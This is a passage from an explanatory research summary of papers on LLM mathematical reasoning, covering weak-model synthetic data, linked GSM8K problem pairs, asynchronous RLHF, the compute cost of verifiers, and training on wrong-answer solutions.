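The weak model was Gemma2 9B and the strong one was Gemma2 27B, which has three times as many parameters. The low budget allowed 3 solutions per problem from the weak model or 1 from the strong one, and the high budget allowed 30 or 10.

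Three attempts by a small model can be more likely to produce a correct solution than one attempt by a large model. If the small model solves a problem 30% of the time and the large one 50%, three independent attempts by the small model will include a correct solution with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Bansal and colleagues compared the resulting data on coverage, diversity and false positives. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, was 11% higher for the weak model on MATH at the low budget and 6% higher at the high one. Diversity, the average number of different correct solutions per problem, was 86% higher at the low budget and 125% higher at the high one. However, the weak model also had a higher share of false positive solutions, by 7% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, according to human ratings of 50 solutions from each model.

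One false positive concerns the probability that three dice multiply to 180. Only 5, 6 and 6 give that product, and they can come up in three orders, so the probability is 3/216, or 1/72. The sampled solution used 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, but it also counted only three of their six orders, so it still reached 1/72.

#### What fine-tuning on the data did

The researchers kept the solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned three models on them. Gemma 7B learned from solutions written by the other two models. Gemma2 9B learned either from its own solutions or from those of the stronger Gemma2 27B. Gemma2 27B learned either from its own solutions or from those of the weaker 9B model, a setup they called weak-to-strong improvement. The table gives the relative gain from using the weaker model's data instead of the stronger model's, so a rise from 50% to 53% would count as 6%.

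| Model trained | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma2 9B | 3.8% | 2% | 1.5% | about 0 |
| Gemma2 27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The last row is the most surprising, since one might expect a model to learn little from a weaker one. The weaker model's data was better only because there was more of it. With one solution per problem from each model, the stronger model's data was better. The extra solutions helped both by covering more problems and by showing more ways to solve each. When the researchers kept just one correct solution per problem out of 30, the trained models got worse.

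They repeated the MATH experiment with two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, matching them by price because Google had not published their sizes. Flash cost 35 times less per token, so the same budget produced 35 Flash solutions for each Pro solution. Training on the Flash data gave better results than training on the Pro data, by 31.6% for Gemma 7B, 14.4% for Gemma2 9B and 10.9% for Gemma2 27B. Flash data was still better with only five solutions per problem, which cost about a seventh as much as one Pro solution.

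Bansal and colleagues tested whether training on more false positives teaches models to reach right answers by bad reasoning. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the reasoning of the fine-tuned models, averaging three runs to reduce noise. The models trained on weak data had false positive rates as good as those of the models trained on strong data. This is decent evidence that the extra false positives didn't make the models' reasoning worse, although the automatic judge makes mistakes too.

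Bansal and colleagues also tested only one round of training and left repeated training for later work. In Zhang's 2026 self-training experiment (a different paper from *Generative Verifiers*), rejecting solutions with faulty reasoning gave a clear gain over five rounds. That experiment did not compare weak and strong sources, but it suggests that false positives do more harm when a model repeatedly trains on its own output.

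The advantage of weak data was less consistent in other settings. On programming tasks at the high budget, where the two Gemma models had similar coverage, strong data was better for the student and weak data was better for the 9B model. When the researchers did not use known answers, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong, and strong data was slightly better. Flash data was still better than Pro data in that setting, probably because Flash was already a better model.

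The sampling ratio also needs care with newer models because it assumes that both models write solutions of about the same length. That was reasonable for the short solutions of 2024, but Montgomery and colleagues let their reasoning model write up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. If a smaller model reasons for twice as long as a larger one, it produces half as many samples as the ratio predicts for the same compute. The comparison would have to count tokens, and the 3-to-1 result for Gemma2 is weak evidence of how it would turn out.

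### Two easy problems in a row

High scores on GSM8K can hide large differences between models. In October 2024, Hosseini and colleagues showed this by pairing GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. Hosseini was first author of the paper, which appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on "System-2" reasoning, or slow, deliberate thought.

One pair begins with the problem about Scottish unicorns, whose answer, 6, becomes X in the second problem. There, Zack's locker is half as big as Timothy's, Peter's is a quarter as big as Zack's, and Peter's is X cubic inches. Timothy's locker is therefore 8X, or 48 cubic inches. Neither problem is hard, and linking them adds only the step of substituting 6 for X.

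To build 1,200 such pairs, the researchers replaced a number in each second problem with X and computed the new answer by running a program that solved it. They chose pairs whose new answer was a positive whole number close to the old one, to keep the arithmetic about as easy. They also had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro attempt the changed problems, and inspected by hand any problem where fewer than 4 of 16 attempts matched the program's answer. About a quarter of the problems needed attention.

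A model that solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second ones should solve about 81% of the pairs, since it has to get both right. The reasoning gap is the difference between the actual result and this expectation:

Δ = S(pairs) − S₁ × S₂

S₁ and S₂ are the model's accuracies on the two sets of problems when they are given separately. A negative Δ means the model does worse on pairs than expected from S₁ and S₂. The table shows Δ, in percentage points, for a more expensive and a cheaper model from each of four families.

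| Family | More expensive model | Gap | Cheaper model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | −1.1 | GPT-4o mini | −14.2 |
| Gemini | 1.5 Pro | −5.8 | 1.5 Flash | −11.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | −4.9 | 8B | −27.5 |
| Gemma2 | 27B | −18.0 | 9B | −37.3 |

GPT-4o mini almost matched GPT-4o on ordinary GSM8K problems, so the standard test barely showed the difference between them. Training for mathematics did not remove the difficulty with linked problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised model from Alibaba, solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60% of the linked pairs of grade-school problems.

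#### Why the pairs are harder

Leakage of GSM8K problems into the training data cannot explain most of the gap. If models had memorised the answers, they would have done worse when the numbers changed. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by separately giving models the second problems, which had new numbers and new answers. Most models did about as well on these as on the originals.

The evidence suggested two other causes. Some models failed the first problem more often when a second one followed it, even though the first did not depend on the second. They missed details such as "each" or "per month". Models also often failed the second problem after answering the first correctly, although they could solve the second separately.

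A further test on four Llama 3 and Gemma2 models helps to separate these causes. Accuracy on the second problem fell only slightly when the first problem was present but irrelevant, and much more when the second problem needed the first one's answer. The models' main difficulty in the second step was therefore using a result they had just worked out, with the extra text adding only a little.

Some of the weakness may come from overfitting to the benchmark. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma2 27B on GSM8K solutions, some written by people and some by the model itself. Accuracy on the linked pairs rose for the first 100 training steps but had fallen by step 400, while accuracy on GSM8K kept rising. This matters for STaR and V-STaR, whose generators also learn from their own solutions, because a model's GSM8K score can rise while its more general ability declines.

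Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, showed a similar pattern in small models. It raised Gemma2 9B's score by 22.8 points on GSM8K but by only 4.8 on pairs. Llama 3 70B instead gained more on pairs (19.0 points) than on GSM8K (8.6). Small models also benefited more from writing their solutions as Python code, which raised accuracy on pairs by 149% in relative terms for Mistral 7B but by 2% for Llama 3 70B.

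The gap for GPT-4o was already close to zero, so two linked grade-school problems hardly challenged the best models. *R-Horizon* (2025) tested reasoning models on longer series of problems, however, and found that their accuracy fell further below the theoretical level as the series grew. The models made more errors on individual problems and often stopped before answering all of them.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found a related weakness within single mathematics problems. It tested several newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b. For 33 to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every intermediate step separately but not the whole problem, even when it had an outline of the steps and their answers. The paper calls this a composition gap, but its percentages cannot be compared directly with Hosseini's because it counts such problems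 instead of comparing accuracy with a predicted value. The results still support the earlier finding that models that can solve the parts cannot reliably solve the whole, and they show that the weakness persisted in models newer than those of 2024.

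## Reinforcement learning and the cost of checking answers (2024 to 2026)

Hosseini's two 2025 papers on verification examine how much computing power is worth using to check answers, which the 2024 work on verifiers had not settled. Both build on reinforcement learning or on models trained with it. Hosseini also contributed to two 2024 papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots to give responses people prefer.

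### Reproducing and speeding up RLHF

In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from its starting point. The reward model's loss has the same form as that of V-STaR's DPO verifier, but its scores come from a separate output rather than from the model's own probabilities.

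OpenAI used this method in 2020 to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the system from scratch with openly available Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. As in OpenAI's work, larger models wrote better summaries. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat OpenAI's released model, though it had only 1.3 billion parameters.

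The paper's practical value is its list of more than 20 details that affect whether the training works. For example, if the filler token used to bring texts to equal length is also the token that marks the end of a text, training ignores the end marker along with the filler, and the model often fails to stop writing. dblp lists Hosseini as third of six authors.

The second paper made RLHF faster. Normally the model writes a batch of responses and is then trained on them, and each stage waits for the other. The two stages also suit different software. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a library built for generation wrote text 12 times faster than a popular training library.

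In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran generation and training at the same time on separate chips, so that training would not have to wait for new responses. While the current model writes responses, the training chips use those written by the previous version. The training samples are therefore always slightly out of date, or "off-policy", and the model learns less well from them.

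To test the effect of training on old samples, the researchers generated N batches at once and trained on them one after another, so the last batch was N − 1 updates old. With PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard RLHF algorithm, results were similar for N = 1 and N = 2 but got worse as N rose to 64. The most robust algorithm was online DPO, in which the reward model ranks two newly written responses and the language model is trained on that ranking with the DPO loss. Larger language models also tolerated old samples better, while larger reward models made no difference.

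The speed-ups came with samples one update old:

| Task | Model | Time, alternating | Time, simultaneous | Result, alternating | Result, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 230 | 142 | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| GSM8K | Rho 1B | 218 minutes | 129 minutes | 52.2% | 52.6% |

The chatbot result is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's response to a human-written one. The paper describes the chatbot run as about 40% faster and the GSM8K run as about 70% faster, but the two figures are calculated differently. The time saved was almost equal, at 38% for the chatbot and 41% for GSM8K. The chatbot comparison is good evidence that simultaneous training itself saves time, because both versions used the fast generation library. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledged that well-optimised alternating systems would probably beat their set-up.

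Hosseini wrote some early code for the project, gave feedback and helped edit the paper. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 models used the method, and a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), bases its diagram of asynchronous training on the one in the paper. According to the textbook, the approach suits reasoning models because one very long answer can hold up a whole batch in alternating training.

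In *Stable Asynchrony* (February 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues described asynchronous training as increasingly central to work on large models. They found that a few responses dominate each update when samples are very old, but they kept training stable with samples up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports results on competition mathematics and code that are as good as or better than those of a standard method that uses fresh samples.

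### More solutions or more checks?

*Generative Verifiers* had compared GenRM with self-consistency at an equal number of solutions, without counting the compute that GenRM's written checks use. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, April 2025) compared the two methods at equal total compute. Hosseini was one of its three joint first authors, and the paper already lists Google DeepMind beside Mila as an affiliation.

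The accounting assumes that one model, or two of the same size, writes both the solutions and the checks, so compute depends only on the number of tokens. If the model writes S solutions and V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total compute is proportional to

C(S, V) = S × (1 + λV)

Self-consistency uses no checks, so V is 0 and the total compute is S. For the fine-tuned GenRM, λ was 2 because the limit was 2,048 tokens per check and 1,024 per solution. A solution with 32 checks therefore takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute. Four such solutions take 260 units, slightly more than the 256 units needed for 256 solutions with self-consistency.

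With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, GenRM needed only a quarter as many solutions as self-consistency to reach the same accuracy. But when Singhi and colleagues included the compute used to check those solutions, GenRM needed 8 times as much compute as self-consistency. Self-consistency stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and GenRM eventually did better, but a gain of 3.8% took 128 times the compute. The pattern was similar for other models and tests. In the table, compute is a multiple of what self-consistency used.

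| Model | Test | Compute for GenRM to match | GenRM's later gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to check | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to check | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost 100% | 256× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned to check | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to check | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted to check | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

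QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, so the result extends beyond the short solutions of 2024. The exact gains are less certain because the MATH test had only 128 problems, which makes 3.8% about five problems at most. The evidence that self-consistency is better at small budgets is much stronger, since self-consistency did better in every comparison.

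GenRM compares better with self-consistency on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. On the hardest level of MATH, GenRM with 32 checks achieved a relative improvement of up to 30% over self-consistency. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt, so better verifiers could let GenRM overtake self-consistency at a lower compute budget.

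Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget, C, between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution to C^0.39. With 100 times the compute, the best split therefore has about 14 times as many solutions and about 6 times as many checks of each.

These results show that GenRM is less efficient than it seemed, but they don't settle which verifier to use. The paper did not test discriminative verifiers, which Montgomery and colleagues later found to be a useful addition to voting that takes little compute. It also had GenRM pick the highest-scoring solution, which ignores how many solutions agree. Adding up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer might have made GenRM competitive with less compute.

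### One model that solves and checks

Checking an answer takes much less compute if the verifier responds with a single word, as the original GenRM did without a chain of thought. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train such a verifier on data that reinforcement learning already produces. Kusha Sareen led the project and ran almost all the experiments. Hosseini, the last author, conceived and supervised the project with Rishabh Agarwal in an advisory role.

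#### Why the value function disappeared

Reinforcement learning for mathematics typically gives a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. The reward is more informative when compared with the expected reward, because success on a hard problem deserves more reinforcement than success on an easy one. PPO estimates the expected reward with a value function, a learned network that predicts the reward a partly written solution will earn. For large language models, this network is slow, uses a lot of memory and is often inaccurate.

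Newer methods estimate the expectation from several solutions to the same problem. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training signal for solution i, called its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is the solution's own reward. If one of four solutions is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Leave-one-out PPO instead subtracts the average reward of the other solutions, which gives 1 and about −0.33.

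*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO must wait for every solution in a group before it can update the model, which causes trouble in asynchronous training.

Sareen and colleagues focused on a different drawback of removing the value function. A value function can also score finished solutions, because its predicted reward estimates whether the answer is right. Without one, a developer who wants to choose among many solutions has to train a separate verifier or prompt the model to judge them.

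#### The added objective

Their method, RLV, keeps whichever reinforcement-learning method the developer has chosen and adds a second task. After the model has written solutions and received rewards, it also learns to judge them with a "Yes" or "No", as the basic GenRM did. The combined objective, which training maximises, is

J = J(RL) + w × J(verify)

J(RL) is the usual reinforcement-learning objective. J(verify) is the average log-probability of the right verdict, over equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and w sets how much the verdicts count. The method requires no extra data collection and no second model. Weighted voting, which adds up the scores for each answer, was often the best way to use the resulting scores. Montgomery and colleagues used the same voting method.

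#### What it gained

Most experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on MATH for three hours on four chips. The baseline was the same model trained without the second task and prompted to judge its own solutions. With 512 solutions per problem, RLV was 4% more accurate than the baseline on a 500-problem MATH test, and it could match the baseline with up to 32 times fewer solutions. On graduate-level physics questions, which it had not trained on, the gain was more than 10%. The paper's abstract gives a gain of over 20% on MATH, but that probably includes the benefit of drawing many solutions.

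PPO's value function worked as a verifier, but less well than RLV. Adding a separate output for the score, as in a discriminative verifier, made the model worse at both solving problems and checking answers. RLV, which uses one model for both tasks, checked answers about as accurately as a separate verifier trained on the same solutions.

With GRPO, raising w increased the accuracy of the verdicts from about 50%, which is chance, to about 80%, but pass@1 fell from about 54% to 35%. Leave-one-out PPO had no such conflict at moderate settings, and pass@1 was highest when w was about 1. RLV can therefore make a model worse at solving problems when it is combined with GRPO, one of the most popular methods.

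The verifier's scores can also determine how long the model reasons. Sareen and colleagues let a small reasoning model write up to 1,024 tokens per solution, then 2,048 and then 4,096, stopping once the winning answer's score was high enough. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily with the average length. This method uses more compute on the problems that need it, unlike methods that use a fixed number of solutions or checks.

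All of this work used small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that judged answers without writing out their reasoning. Sareen and colleagues left written checks for later work because a model needs separate training examples or reinforcement learning to learn to write them.

### Puzzles that take several turns

The mathematics problems above state everything the solver needs. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), Badola and colleagues tested models on games in which they have to find information or stay consistent over a conversation. A program plays the other side and scores the result, so checking needs no human or learned judge. Hosseini was third of ten authors. There are five games:

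- In Word Guess, the model looks for a secret five-letter word, with feedback on each guess.
- In Movie Recommendation, it asks a simulated user to choose between pairs of films ten times, then picks a film the user should like from a new list.
- In Circuit Decoding, it feeds inputs to hidden logic circuits and has to work out what each circuit does.
- In Word Chaining, the players take turns choosing a listed word that starts with the last letter of the previous one.
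- In Twenty Questions, the model chooses a word and must answer questions about it without contradicting itself.

The main models compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all did well on Twenty Questions but had considerable room to improve on the other tasks. Among the older Gemini 2.0 models, scores on Twenty Questions ranged from 82.5% for the cheapest to 95.5% for the most expensive, and scores on Circuit Decoding ranged from 4.1% to 32.2%. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current ability.

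Badola and colleagues attributed most errors to poor instruction following, faulty reasoning and poor planning. In the film game, a weak model tried to test whether the user cared about soundtracks by comparing two films that both scored high on soundtrack. It also drew firm conclusions from single answers and asked its last question after it had already reached its final conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually compared films that differed in only a few ways, and revised its conclusions when a new answer contradicted them.

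To test asking and recommending separately, the researchers had one model ask the questions and another make the recommendation. The pair scored 75.2% when Gemini 2.5 Pro asked and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended, and 75.7% with the roles reversed. The paper emphasises how much a strong recommender can make up for weaker questions, but the similar scores suggest that good questions mattered about as much.

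### Learning from solutions with wrong answers

V-STaR used wrong solutions as examples of what a verifier should reject, whereas *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, December 2025) fine-tuned models to imitate wrong solutions. Hosseini was third of seven authors on the paper, which was the latest in dblp's list as of 28 January 2026.

The researchers had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write solutions and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models on human-written solutions, the right-answer solutions or the wrong-answer ones. For some tests, they also had the large model paraphrase the human solutions. The table gives the best accuracy that Gemma 2 2B reached with each kind of data.

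| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 29% | 17% | 22% |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 40% | 19% | 26% |
| Model-written, right answer | 38% | 23% | 29% |
| Human-written, paraphrased | not given | 20% | 28% |

The wrong-answer solutions beat the human ones on all three tests, though the gain varied and on MATH was ten problems out of 500. Right answers still helped on most tasks. In Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the same model reached 36% with right-answer solutions and 16% with wrong-answer ones.

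Chandra and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that model-written text is easier for the smaller model to learn from because it is closer to what that model would write itself. Before any training, the smaller model's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on both kinds of model-written solutions. The other is that a solution with a wrong answer may have mostly sound steps and a single arithmetic error.

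They tested the second explanation by having the large model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixing these into the right-answer data for MATH. Accuracy fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were. The flawed solutions had the same low starting loss as the good ones, so closeness to the model's own writing cannot be enough, and the model also needs some sound reasoning to imitate.

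The paraphrasing test supports the first explanation, since the content was meant to stay the same. With the larger Gemma 2 9B, paraphrased human solutions gave the best MATH result, 37%, compared with 30% for the originals. But paraphrasing barely changed the measured closeness, so that measure may not reflect what made the new wording easier to learn. Chandra and colleagues acknowledged that the measure is indirect.

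### Checking without an answer key

Chandra and colleagues also read ten of the large Gemma model's solutions that had the right answer, and judged four to be false positives because their reasoning was fundamentally flawed. The sample is small, but a reward based on the final answer would have given all ten solutions the full reward.

This limits RLV too, because its verifier learns from such rewards to answer "Yes" to false positives. Singhi and colleagues used the same kind of label to filter the checks they trained on. Judging the reasoning itself matters most in research, where there is often no known answer to compare with. Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind presented in February 2026, has a verifier that works in natural language. Such a verifier can check an argument that has no answer key, but without a key it is harder to measure how often the verifier is wrong.
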